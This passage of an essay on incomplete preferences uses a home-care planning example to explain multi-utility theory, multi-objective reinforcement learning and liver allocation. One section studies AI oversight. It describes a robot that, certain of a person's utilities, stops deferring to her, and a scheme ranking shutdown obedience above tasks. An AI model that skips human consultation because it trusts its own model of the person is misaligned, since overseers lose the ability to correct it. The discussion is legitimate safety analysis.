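A decision maker should then act on a permissible preference, so it matters whose preference it is. If the widow prefers B and her doctor prefers A, neither is being unreasonable. A program that follows the doctor favors one reasonable preference over another, and its designers can't justify that by saying that the doctor knows better.

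### What more data can settle

Some facts are worth collecting whichever of these views is right. If a specialist found that the widow would never walk again without daily physiotherapy, B might no longer be a serious option. The views differ about what to do once the program has all the ordinary facts about both weeks.

On the epistemic view, the plans have a true ranking, so the program should keep collecting judgments, treat each as evidence of the plans' true values, and let the errors average out. If nobody can know the truth, the program can only hedge. On the other views, there is no hidden ranking to discover. Andersson and Herlitz say of cases like the student's that asking friends or experts won't help determine whether duties to one's country matter more than duties to one's parents.

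On the epistemic view, the program may still have good reason to ask the widow, but her answer is evidence about how the plans compare, and enough other evidence could outweigh it. If the plans are on a par, or if both preferences are permissible, her commitment or preference settles the choice.

The daughter's choices can help show whether the plans are equal. An even split between A and B is not enough evidence, but her choices about A+ provide more. A simple statistical model gives each plan a fixed value and adds independent random errors of the same kind. If she splits evenly between A and B, the model assigns them equal values and predicts that she will pick A+ over B as often as she picks A+ over A. If she always picks A+ over A but still splits evenly between A+ and B, the model is wrong.

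The program could therefore use the small-improvement argument to test for ties. But the daughter's answers would not show whether the gap comes from ignorance, vagueness, incomparability or parity. The designer has to decide in advance whether the program should respond to a gap by collecting more answers or leaving the choice to the widow.

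## How can preferences with gaps be written down exactly?

A program can leave a choice to the widow only if its designers can record a gap in her preferences. Economists record such gaps by dropping the completeness axiom, keeping as much of the rest of expected utility theory as possible, and describing a person by a set of utility functions instead of one.

### From one utility function to many

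Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who can't compare every pair of options. He looked for a single utility function that gives a higher expected utility to any gamble a person prefers to another, and equal expected utility to gambles she is indifferent between. She can then always accept the option with the highest expected utility, because she prefers nothing else on offer to it.

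A planner with one fixed weight can work this way. Suppose the permissible weights on health run from 0.4 to 0.6. An engineer who sets the weight at 0.55 gets A+ every week, one who sets it at 0.45 gets B, and she prefers no other plan to either. But a weight of 0.55 also ranks A+ above B, and she has no such preference. Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that a function of this kind extends her preferences to a complete ranking, so nobody can tell from it where she was undecided.

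Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem with a whole set of utility functions, U:

p ≽ q exactly when, for each u in U, E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u]

Here p and q are gambles, ≽ means "is at least as good as", and E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to the function u. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation. Two gambles are equally good if every function gives them the same expected utility. One is better if no function gives it less expected utility than the other and at least one gives it more. There is a preferential gap if some functions give the first gamble more expected utility and others give the second more.

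Such a set exists if and only if the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. (The theorem also needs a technical condition on the prizes, which any finite list of plans meets.) The usual form of continuity fails here because it requires some gamble between A+ and F to be exactly as good as A, and with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, no gamble is. If the chance of A+ is above about 85%, the gamble is better than A at every weight, and if it is below about 69%, the gamble is worse at every weight. Anywhere in between, there is a gap. The theorem's form of continuity requires only that if "at least as good as" holds at every step as two gambles approach their limits, it also holds between the limits.

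Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique, except that we can rescale a function, add a constant to it, or include averages of functions already in the set without changing the preferences represented. The two weights 0.4 and 0.6 therefore represent the same preferences as the whole interval between them, and we can't infer how many goods or points of view a person has from the number of functions. The ends of the interval do depend on her preferences. If her utilities are weighted sums, the 85% corresponds to a weight of 0.4 and the 69% to 0.6.

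Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, also drop transitivity and continuity, and show that independence alone is enough for a looser kind of expected utility representation. But constraints can violate independence itself, so a theory that allows for gaps by dropping only completeness cannot represent those constraints.

### The six plans

Each plan's total is a straight-line function of the weight, so it is enough to compare plans at the two ends of the interval.

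| Plan | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| A+ | 4.60 | 5.90 |
| B | 5.60 | 4.40 |
| C | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| D | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| F | 3.28 | 4.92 |

The ranking of A and B reverses between the two ends of the weight range, so there is a gap between them, and replacing A with A+ doesn't close it. F ranks below A at both ends, even though neither plan Pareto-dominates the other. One plan Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both goods and better on one. F would rank above A only if the weight on health exceeded 0.9.

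C ranks below both A and B under every function in the set. Someone who values balance may find this wrong, and no weighting will satisfy her, because none makes C the best plan. But the theorem does not require weighted sums. Its functions must average over chances in the usual way, but they can combine health and company in any way. One function could score each plan by the lower of its two goods, which ranks C first. Adding this function to the set creates a gap between A and C.

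The new function also gives A and A+ the same score. Under Dubra and colleagues' rule, A+ is still better, because the other functions score it higher and none scores it lower. Evren studies a stricter rule that requires every function to score the better option higher, so A+ would no longer count as better than A. Evren compares the looser rule to a coalition of people who respect Pareto dominance, and the stricter one to a person with several possible selves. Any of those selves could choose alone without picking something the person disprefers. A self who looked only at the lower score might pick A over A+, so the stricter rule can't count A+ as better.

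Given a set of utilities, the program could keep every plan that no other plan beats, or only those that are best according to at least one function. Suppose the weights run from 0.3 to 0.7. C now passes the pairwise test, because it beats A+ at 0.3 and B at 0.7, but it isn't best at any weight. Evren proves that for preferences under the stricter rule, the two methods keep the same options once those options include every gamble among the plans. For example, a coin toss between A+ and B beats C at every weight.

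### How much does an interval claim?

The width of the interval determines how far the engineer reduces the two goods to a common scale. The table shows how many of the fifteen possible pairs of plans have each outcome.

| Permissible weights on health | Ranked pairs | Ties | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

A single weight makes the goods fully commensurable. If every weight is allowed, one option ranks above another only when it Pareto-dominates it, at least under the rule of Dubra and colleagues. Under Evren's stricter rule, there is a gap even between A+ and A, since they tie when health has no weight. An engineer who chooses weights from 0.4 to 0.6 is claiming that one point of health is worth between two-thirds of a point and one and a half points of company.

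A new natural lawyer will say that this is already partial commensuration, since it limits an exchange rate she thinks doesn't exist. The engineer might answer that the limits only summarize judgments about particular plans. To check this, suppose the family judges that A and B are both better than C. If utilities are weighted sums, the weight on health must be between one-third and two-thirds. Narrowing that range to between 0.4 and 0.6 changes only one of the fifteen comparisons, by putting F above D. Nobody in the family made that judgment, and F requires lying to the widow.

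The natural lawyer's objection holds for intervals of weights but not for every set of utility functions, as the case without risk shows. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, find that when there are no gambles to rank, the requirements for a representation are surprisingly weak, unless the set of functions has to be finite. A simple construction shows why. Each plan gets a function that assigns 1 to every plan at least as good as it and 0 to all the others. If the preferences are transitive, one plan is at least as good as another exactly when every function gives the first at least as high a value as the second. The functions contain no exchange rate between health and company. An engineer could therefore record the family's judgments, add whatever follows from them by transitivity, and leave every other pair open. This record would give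 the program no information about a new plan until somebody compared it with the old ones.

The sharp ends of an interval are also hard to believe. A plan that scores 4.39 for both health and company is worse than A at every permissible weight, because A's lowest total is 4.4. Raising both scores to 4.41 turns the pair into a gap. According to Chang's principle from the chaining argument, such a small change can't make comparable options incomparable. Anyone who accepts the principle must either give up the sharp interval or deny that its gaps are cases of incomparability.

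Whatever the gap is, the interval replaces one suspiciously exact number with two, but an engineer can check how much depends on them. With weights from 0.35 to 0.65, fourteen of the fifteen comparisons stay the same, and the exception is again F against D. The verdicts people care about here don't depend on the exact endpoints, though they might with a different list of plans.

### Parity, incomparability and doubts about the facts

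A plain set of utility functions can show a gap between plans A and B, but it can't distinguish parity from incomparability. Rabinowicz's account can, because it allows each permissible preference ordering to contain gaps. The plans are on a par if some permissible orderings rank A above B and others rank B above A, and incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them.

Suppose the widow may rationally adopt any single weight from 0.4 to 0.6. She may then prefer A or prefer B, so the two are on a par. Now suppose she is rationally required to keep the whole interval open. She must then have a gap in her preferences, and A and B are incomparable. Both cases produce the same list of better and worse plans, so an engineer who stores only the interval loses the difference between them. It makes sense to ask which plan she prefers in the first case, but in the second she can only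 pick one, and it would be a mistake to record her pick as a preference.

Gaps can also come from uncertainty about facts. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a model with a single utility function and a set of probabilities. One option is better than another if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls this indecisiveness in beliefs and contrasts it with indecisiveness in tastes, which a set of utilities captures.

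Suppose the weight on health is fixed at 0.5, and A's health score of 8 is an average of 9 if the physiotherapy works and 4 if it doesn't, with an 80% chance that it works. A and B then have the same total, 5. If her doctors will say only that the chance is between 70% and 90%, A's total could be anything from 4.75 to 5.25, and there is a gap. A scan of her hip might close this gap but couldn't close one that comes from the weights, so a program that treats both kinds alike may order useless tests or skip useful ones.

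### Telling indifference from indecision

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and many have assumed that preferences inferred this way must be complete. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, reject this assumption. They weaken a standard condition on choice, the weak axiom of revealed preference, and show that we can then tell from people's choices whether they are indifferent or undecided.

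Suppose the widow would accept either A or B when those are the only plans, and either A+ or B when all three are available. The standard axiom says a plan is acceptable if she has ever chosen it when *some* currently acceptable plan was available. She has accepted A when B was available, and B is still acceptable, so A should be too, and her choices break the axiom. The weaker axiom requires A to be acceptable only if she has accepted it in the presence of *every* currently acceptable plan. She has never accepted A when A+ was available, so her choices are consistent with this axiom.

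Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, explain how the resulting test works. A person is indifferent between two options if she doesn't prefer either one and they compare in the same way with every third option. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B fail this test on two options. A+ is better than A but not better than B, and F is worse than A but not worse than B. If the menu lacked such options and contained only A, B, C and D, we would have to classify A and B as indifferent, because both are better than C and D.

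People sometimes decline to choose because two options are too close to tell apart, which can look like a gap in their preferences. Suppose the widow notices only differences of more than 0.2 points, and B is 0.1 better than A. If A+ is 0.25 better than A, she can tell A+ from A, but she can't tell either of them from B. A larger improvement can distinguish this case from a real gap. If A improves by more than 0.4 points, twice her threshold, she should see that it beats B. But when the gap comes from weights of 0.4 to 0.6, even raising A's health score to a perfect 10 would not make it better than B at every weight.

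The method of collecting answers also limits what an experimenter can find. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. The experimenter then drew one menu at random for each person. Those who had chosen everything on it received a random item, while those who had chosen only some items lost money if they took one they had not chosen. One hundred of the 138 came close to maximizing a utility function, and 83% of those were indifferent between at least two items. This is good evidence that forcing people to pick one item hides real ties. But the analysis assumes complete preferences, so a person who chose two items because she was torn between them would look indifferent.

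Letting people postpone a choice can show where their preferences are incomplete. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes experimental subjects who departed from textbook rationality by deferring, though the choices they did make could be consistent. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained the behavior better than the textbook model. In this model, people choose if one option is at least as good as all the others and otherwise defer. The widow would choose A+ from a menu of A+, C and D, but defer if B were added. The planner could therefore learn something from a "not now" button that a forced choice can't reveal, though some people will press it because they are tired.

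### Incomplete preferences and AI safety

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have complete objectives. Some systems already let people say they are unsure or indifferent, but then treat the answer as no information or as a near tie. Eckersley wants them to also allow for the possibility that the person is torn between aims she can't trade off.

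Part of the argument comes from population ethics, where strongly held judgments can run in a circle. Suppose we judge that Y is better than X, that Z is better than Y and that X is better than Z. Leaving only the last comparison open doesn't work, because the other two already imply that Z is better than X. Eckersley proves that designers have to leave at least two comparisons in any such circle open. They also have to decide what the system does when it faces an open comparison, and Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random.

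*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* connects gaps in preferences to human oversight. It models a robot that learns a person's preferences from her choices and then proposes an action. The robot can carry out the action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may stop it. If the robot is certain of her utilities but believes that she makes random errors, it never gains by deferring. Suppose it is certain that A is worth 5.1 to her and B is worth 5.0. If it asks her, she might pick either one, so the expected utility is lower than the 5.1 it would get by choosing A without asking.

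Forced choices can make a rational person look error-prone in this way. The paper supposes that she has two utilities and, when she must choose, combines them with a weight that varies from choice to choice. If the widow's daughter draws her weight uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6, she picks A over B half the time, A+ over B 60% of the time, and A+ over A every time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility will attribute the variation to mistakes, and if it is also certain what that utility is, it will stop consulting her.

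This is a good reason to let people answer that they can't compare two options. It doesn't show that forced choices always remove oversight, since a robot that is uncertain about her utilities may still defer. The extra answer also isn't enough by itself, because the paper's results show that if she really does make errors and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is still the worse option, even when the robot allows for incomparability.

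The paper also shows that a program can learn incomplete preferences. In a small simulation, the program recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices in which the simulated person could keep more than one option. It recovered them only up to order-preserving transformations, so it learned how each function ranked the options but nothing about any exchange rate between the two. For the widow's plans, the program would learn which weeks are better for health and which are better for company, but would have no basis for ranking A above F. To get an interval of weights, someone would have to supply further judgments.

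"Non-Archimedean" in the title refers to values so important that no amount of a lesser value can match them. The paper applies the idea to a robot that should shut down when told to. A fixed bonus for obeying fails if the robot can gain more by finishing enough tasks. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 4 equals infinity plus 5, so the robot could no longer rank its tasks. The paper proposes keeping two utilities in strict order, with obedience first and the tasks used only to break ties. This works best for a clear command like "shut down". If a rule against killing had the same priority and the robot took it literally, the robot might never drive a car, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident.

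## What do Pareto methods compute, and what do they leave undecided?

A program that records gaps in a person's preferences has no single score to maximize, so it needs another learning target. One option is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the program keeps a separate reward for each good, finds the policies that could be best under some way of combining the rewards, and leaves the choice among those policies to a later step.

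### The front and the coverage set

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the ordinary process, but its reward function returns a reward vector, with one number for each objective. The value of a policy π is then a vector too:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward vector at step t, and each objective has its own sum. The home-care example uses weekly averages instead of discounted sums, so the value of A is (8, 2), where 8 is the average for health.

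Unlike two numbers, two vectors can't always be ranked. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. Among the widow's six plans, A+ dominates A and F, and C dominates D, which leaves A+, B and C on the front. Without A+, the better exercise program, F would have the highest health score and would join A, B and C on the front, because neither score reflects that F requires lying to the widow.

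If we know only that the widow wants more of each good, we can't safely remove any more policies. If we also know that she would combine the goods with fixed weights, a smaller set is enough. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a convex coverage set as one that contains, for every choice of weights, at least one policy with the highest weighted sum. For the widow, that set is A+ and B. A+ has the highest weighted sum when the weight on health is above 0.48, and B does when it is below. C is left out because it scores 4 at every weight, while the better of A and B never scores less than 5.

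### How the algorithms work

The simplest method repeats an ordinary learning run with different weights. The engineer sets the weight on health to 0, turns each reward vector into a weighted sum, trains an agent on that sum, and records the learned policy and its value vector. She repeats this at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, then deletes the duplicates. On the widow's plans, these eleven runs would find B five times and A+ six times.

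A better search uses earlier results to choose the next weight. Once the runs at 0 and 1 have found B and A+, the engineer can calculate that the two tie at a weight of 0.48, with 5.12 points each. Any plan that beats both at some weight must also beat them at 0.48, so one more run there is enough to show that nothing is missing. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls methods that repeat single-objective runs "outer loop" and methods that learn many policies at once "inner loop".

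Another approach trains one neural network that takes the weights as an input alongside the state. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. In each round of training, the program draws weights at random, acts on its current policy for those weights, and adjusts the network to increase the weighted sum of rewards. Because all the weights share one network, experience at one setting helps at the others. After training, a user enters her weights and gets the matching policy. Chen and colleagues also train the agent on reward functions beyond the weighted sums it will need, and their version outperformed earlier methods on a range of standard tasks.

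For the widow, such a network would work like a slider. As she moved it from company toward health, her week would change once, from B to A+, and no position would give her C.

Ordinary Q-learning estimates one number for each action in each state, the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can. Pareto Q-learning instead stores a set of value vectors and needs no weights. It adds the immediate reward vector to each discounted vector that could follow, pools the results for all the actions, and deletes any vector that another dominates.

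Suppose the planner looks two weeks ahead and can book A+, B or C each week. The nine possible sequences produce six different totals. The program discards the (8, 8) from booking C twice, because A+ followed by B gives (10.5, 10), and keeps the other five. Over longer periods the sets can become very large. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, notes that the number of Pareto-optimal values can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Researchers therefore often accept an approximate set, in which every policy left out has a substitute almost as good on every objective.

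### Three scalarization functions

Eventually a single policy has to run, and much of the field assumes it will be chosen with a scalarization function, a rule that turns a value vector into one number. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that the weighted sum is by far the most popular. The worst-objective rule ranks plans by their lower score. The Chebyshev rule measures how far each plan falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best available score for each good, here (8.5, 8). It multiplies the shortfall on each good by that good's weight and ranks plans by the larger result, with the smallest ranked best.

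| Rule | A+ | B | C | Selected plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5.25 | 5 | 4 | A+ |
| Worst objective | 2 | 2 | 4 | C |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | 3 | 3.25 | 2.25 | C |

The Chebyshev rule can select any plan on the front, given suitable weights. It selects C when the weight on health is between about 0.38 and 0.57, A+ when the weight is higher, and B when it is lower.

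The worst-objective rule requires comparing health scores with company scores, though it may look more respectful of incommensurable goods because it never adds the two. It depends on whether a health score of 4 is higher or lower than a company score of 8, and the two scales were never meant to be compared like this. If the engineer had scored company out of 100, the plans would have been A+ (8.5, 20), B (2, 80) and C (4, 40), and the rule would have selected A+. The Chebyshev rule has the same weakness because it compares shortfalls across the two goods. Pareto dominance compares each good only with itself, so rescaling one of the scores can't change the front.

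### Average weeks and actual weeks

The planner could also alternate between A and B, giving the widow an average of 5 for health and 5 for company, which beats C on both. With discounting, alternating still dominates C if the planner starts with A and each week counts for more than half as much as the week before.

Which policies are on a Pareto front depends on which kinds of policy the engineer allows. Roijers and colleagues show this with an example adapted from D. J. White, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent must always make the same choice, all three policies are on the front. If it may alternate between the first two rewards, and the discount factor is above one half, alternating does better on both objectives than always taking (1, 1), which is then no longer on the front.

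But the widow never lives through an average week. In every actual week of the alternating schedule, one of her two scores is 2, while C never gives her less than 4 for either good. Whether alternation is better than C depends on when the program applies the utility function, u. Suppose u is the lower of the two scores, and the program tosses a fair coin each week between A and B:

u(E[return]) = min(5, 5) = 5

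E[u(return)] = ½ min(8, 2) + ½ min(2, 8) = 2

The top line averages the scores and then applies u, which gives the utility of expected returns. The bottom line applies u to each outcome and then averages the results, which gives the expected utility of returns. C scores 4 either way, so it ranks below the coin toss on the first calculation and above it on the second.

Both calculations treat one week as a complete outcome. According to Weng, a scalarization function can apply to each step's reward, the total for a whole history, or the expected value of a policy. The table shows the worst-objective rule applied at each of these three levels, with two-week histories and no discounting.

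| Schedule | Each week | Each two-week history | Expected averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C every week | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternate A and B | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin every week | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Toss a coin once and keep that plan | 2 | 2 | 5 |

With a weighted sum, the level makes no difference to which policy is best. With other functions it usually does.

Hayes and colleagues recommend the utility of expected returns when a person cares about results over many runs, and the expected utility of returns when each run matters by itself. A commuter can make up for a late arrival with an early one if the employer is relaxed, but not if each late arrival brings a fine. A patient may receive a treatment only once, so the result of that one treatment matters. For the widow, the choice depends on how a week without friends affects her. If she can look forward to next week's visits, it may be sensible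 to judge results over a fortnight, but not if seven lonely days do lasting harm. The reward vector doesn't contain this information, so somebody has to supply it.

Expected utility is also harder to maximize. Standard algorithms add the present reward to the value of the future and choose the action with the highest sum, regardless of what the agent has already collected. This doesn't work with the worst-objective rule. In another example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent must choose between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), for a total of (7, 7). If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), because taking (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4). The agent therefore needs to remember its past rewards.

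Most work in the field uses expected returns, so its Pareto fronts can't distinguish a steady week from a gamble with the same average. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by extending Pareto optimality to the whole distribution of returns. There may also be moral reasons to exclude chance altogether. Roijers and colleagues note that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. This objection applies to the coin-toss schedules but not to planned alternation.

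### Can weighted sums find the whole front?

Textbook accounts hold that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) argue that this is a misconception when policies may randomize. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, every weighted average of two achievable value vectors is also achievable. Every policy on the front therefore has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

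The widow's plans show how this can be true even though no weight makes C optimal. Once the planner may mix plans at random, the front becomes the straight line from A+ at (8.5, 2) to B at (2, 8). C is no longer on it, because some mixtures beat C on both goods. At a weight of 0.48, every mixture on the line has the same total, 5.12, so all of them are optimal, as the theorem requires, but the weight does not select among them. At any other weight, the planner books A+ every week or B every week.

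Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results of weighted sums in practice to this problem and to the tendency of most algorithms to produce deterministic policies. A mixture is optimal only when the weights are exact, and the smallest error moves the program to one of the ends. They propose adding a reward term that depends on how the agent spreads its choices among actions. If the term rewards an even spread, the planner shifts gradually from B to A+ as the weight on health rises. The method gave state-of-the-art results on several simulated robot tasks. But the engineer has to decide how much the extra term counts, and that number would affect how often the widow sees her friends, although it has nothing to do with either good.

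*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests how weighted sums perform with an ordinary deterministic learner. The main test was Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game in which a submarine searches for treasure and gets a penalty of 1 for each step. More distant treasures are worth more, and the Pareto front has ten points. Shah and Jeewa trained a version of Q-learning at eleven weight settings, for 400,000 steps each, first with a weighted sum and then with the Chebyshev rule. They compared both with Pareto Q-learning and averaged the results over ten trials.

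| Method | Points found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev rule | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Researchers often judge a whole front by its hypervolume, the size of the region that its policies dominate, down to a fixed reference point. Hypervolume is a poor guide here to how much choice a user has, because the weighted sum scored 97% of the maximum with only two of the ten policies.

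Those two policies, which go to the nearest and farthest treasures, were the extremes. Their discounted values are (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), where the first number is the treasure and the second is the step penalty. Pareto Q-learning missed only one point, (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that chose the farthest treasure about a third of the time, and otherwise the nearest, would collect as much treasure on average as that missing policy with less than half the step penalty. Because the front is concave, some mixture of the two extremes also does better on average than each of the other points between them.

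The experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem. The two policies that the weighted sum found form a complete convex coverage set, so they are enough for anyone who cares only about averages and accepts randomizing. A user who wants a moderate result on every trip needs the eight policies that the weighted sum missed. Similarly, C matters only to someone who cares about each week or rules out mixing.

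The Chebyshev rule did poorly for a different reason. Shah and Jeewa's learner applied the rule to its estimates at each step, which may not produce a Pareto-optimal policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces new algorithms that apply the rule to the value of the whole policy. The paper favors the rule because it gives users more control than a weighted sum, and in theory its weights can select every point on the front. If the planner may mix plans, for instance, equal Chebyshev weights select exactly one mixture, with A+ in 52% of weeks.

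Shah and Jeewa's other test, Four-Room, has three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. With 64 weight settings, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. It also found more policies, 12 against 9 in the results table, although the text gives 14 and 11. Pareto Q-learning, which had preserved the most choice in the small game, could not run because Four-Room has too many state-action combinations for it to store.

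### When the weights arrive

Roijers and colleagues distinguish three situations by when the weights become available. In the first, the weights are known before learning starts, and the program needs to find only one policy. In the second, they become known later. For example, a city might plan its public transport to reduce both delays and pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. It can compute a coverage set in advance and look up the best policy each morning. In the third, which they call decision support, nobody ever states the weights, and people pick a policy from a menu. If a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, a planner could try to price the view from house values, but Roijers and colleagues think it is often easier to choose among real alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs.

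Hayes and colleagues add cases where the program learns a person's preferences during training, her preferences change later, or she reviews her choice before it takes effect. The review may show that the objectives are wrong. Suppose a traffic system treats pollution as one objective, and a map of its results shows high levels around a school. The designers can then add a separate objective for places where children spend time. Similarly, the widow might look at the menu and object that the "company" objective counts a carer's visit the same as a friend's.

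Hayes and colleagues think engineers should not decide alone how to weigh goals against each other. An engineer who writes a single reward has to guess both what people want and how the agent will respond, and doubling the weight on a goal may not double the result. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study trained a controller with one hand-designed reward and got acceptable behavior. The later study tried several utility functions and found better policies.

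The "utility-based approach" of Roijers and colleagues starts from the premise that somebody applies a scalarization function to the value vectors before any policy runs, even if this step is "implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking. They therefore do not conclude that the goods resist weighing. The designer first gathers whatever is known about the user's utility function and decides whether policies may randomize. These two facts determine which policies to compute, which algorithm to use and how the user will choose. Roijers and colleagues contrast this with an "axiomatic" approach, which assumes that the Pareto front is the right answer. By their reasoning, a program needs the full front only when it must return several policies, the utility function may be nonlinear and randomizing is forbidden. If the function is linear or randomizing is allowed, a convex coverage set is enough,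 with mixtures of its members where necessary. If the designer knows a nonlinear function in advance and forbids randomizing, the program needs only the best policy under that function, which may lie outside the convex coverage set. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to problems with a single reward, where a utility function can express attitudes to risk, for example.

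The approach has practical advantages, but it assumes what the natural law theorist denies. Roijers and colleagues take the hidden function as a premise and offer no evidence about how people choose. The widow might pick B because she promised to help a friend move house, or because she has committed to keeping up her friendships. Neither explanation requires her to have given each week a score. Whether her choice still implies a rate of exchange between the goods is a separate question. The algorithms don't need the premise either, since deleting a dominated plan requires only that more of each good is better.

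The premise matters most when it removes options. A designer who assumes that the widow's utility is a weighted sum will compute A+ and B and never show her C. If she would have chosen C, the designer has ruled out her choice before she could make it. A full Pareto front would include C, although it wouldn't show her which comparisons between the options are hard.

### Vector rewards for many values and many people

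Alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to human values, and "pluralistic" alignment takes into account that those values differ and conflict. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, recommend vector rewards for this purpose. Following earlier work by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, they want a system to consider several values, let users adjust the trade-offs, and take account of a diverse group of people.

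Vector rewards suit the first aim because each value can have its own entry. Developers already use this method to train language models on goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A precomputed set of policies suits the second aim. In one system that Vamplew and colleagues describe, the agent learns a Pareto set and watches how a person reacts to its actions. If she seems displeased, it apologizes, revises its model of her preferences and switches to a policy that fits them, without retraining.

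The third aim requires a way to combine people's interests. One proposal gives each person an entry in the reward vector and applies a welfare function. The generalized Gini function sorts people's utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities together, so changing the scale of one person's utility doesn't affect the ranking of options. Vamplew and colleagues also outline a combined design. Its entries stand for values, each person has a utility function over those values, and a welfare function combines the resulting utilities. In 2024 they knew of no agent that worked this way.

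The widow's case shows a difficulty with the combined design. Suppose her doctor gives health a weight of 0.6 and she gives it 0.4. By the earlier totals, A+ is then worth 5.9 to the doctor and 4.6 to her, B is worth 4.4 to the doctor and 5.6 to her, and C is worth 4 to each. A+ beats both B and C when we compare the lower of each option's two utilities, and again when we compare the higher. The Gini function, with any weights, and Nash welfare therefore both rank A+ first. Both rules are meant to be fair, yet they give her the week her doctor prefers, because they treat her as one of two parties to a decision about her own life. Dividing a public budget fairly may require balancing people's utilities in this way, but it is much less clear that decisions about her friendships require it.

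Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. Most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four. But one well-known psychological theory lists ten basic human values, and a system with an objective for each person could need far more. Data is also scarce. The most promising collection of human feedback they found was entirely in English and came from online workers.

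### Dividing donor livers

*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution* (Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, 2019) presents trade-off curves, or fronts, to help policymakers assess ways of distributing livers from deceased donors in the United States. Sending a liver farther can make access more equal between regions, but it takes time and often a flight. The companion website lists each policy's outcomes separately, including deaths on the waiting list and after transplant, how far organs travel, the share that go by air, and how much the typical severity of patients' illness at transplant varies.

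Policymakers can use such a list to see how many more miles of transport come with a given reduction in deaths, without first agreeing on what a mile is worth. The researchers have still made some decisions for them by choosing which outcomes to list and using a variance to represent fairness.

The method of computing the curve matters here too. *An Exact Method for Balancing Efficiency and Equity in the Liver Allocation*, an earlier study, looked at how to redraw the regions within which livers are shared. It describes the frontier between efficiency and geographical equity as "generally nonconcave", so a search with weighted sums could miss some of the compromises. In the home-care example, the planner can make up for a missing compromise by alternating between extremes. A country can hardly alternate between two maps of its transplant regions, and switching maps would not help a patient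 who had already died under the first.

In 2018, the network that runs organ transplantation in the United States began to redesign all its allocation policies. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that combines machine learning, simulation and optimization so that policymakers can explore the Pareto frontier as they deliberate. Policymakers also have to reconcile the conflicting value judgments of many stakeholders, as Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) stress in *Ethics-by-design*, and computing the frontier does not do this for them.

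The policy that policymakers choose still contains weights. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) explains that the new framework scores each candidate for a liver by a weighted sum of medical priority, biology, access to transplants and the efficiency of placing the organ. The policymakers may have compared whole policies by their outcomes, without directly deciding how to trade urgency against distance, but the policy they adopt applies fixed trade-off rates to every patient on the list.

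## Can a Pareto set tell a hard choice from an easy one?

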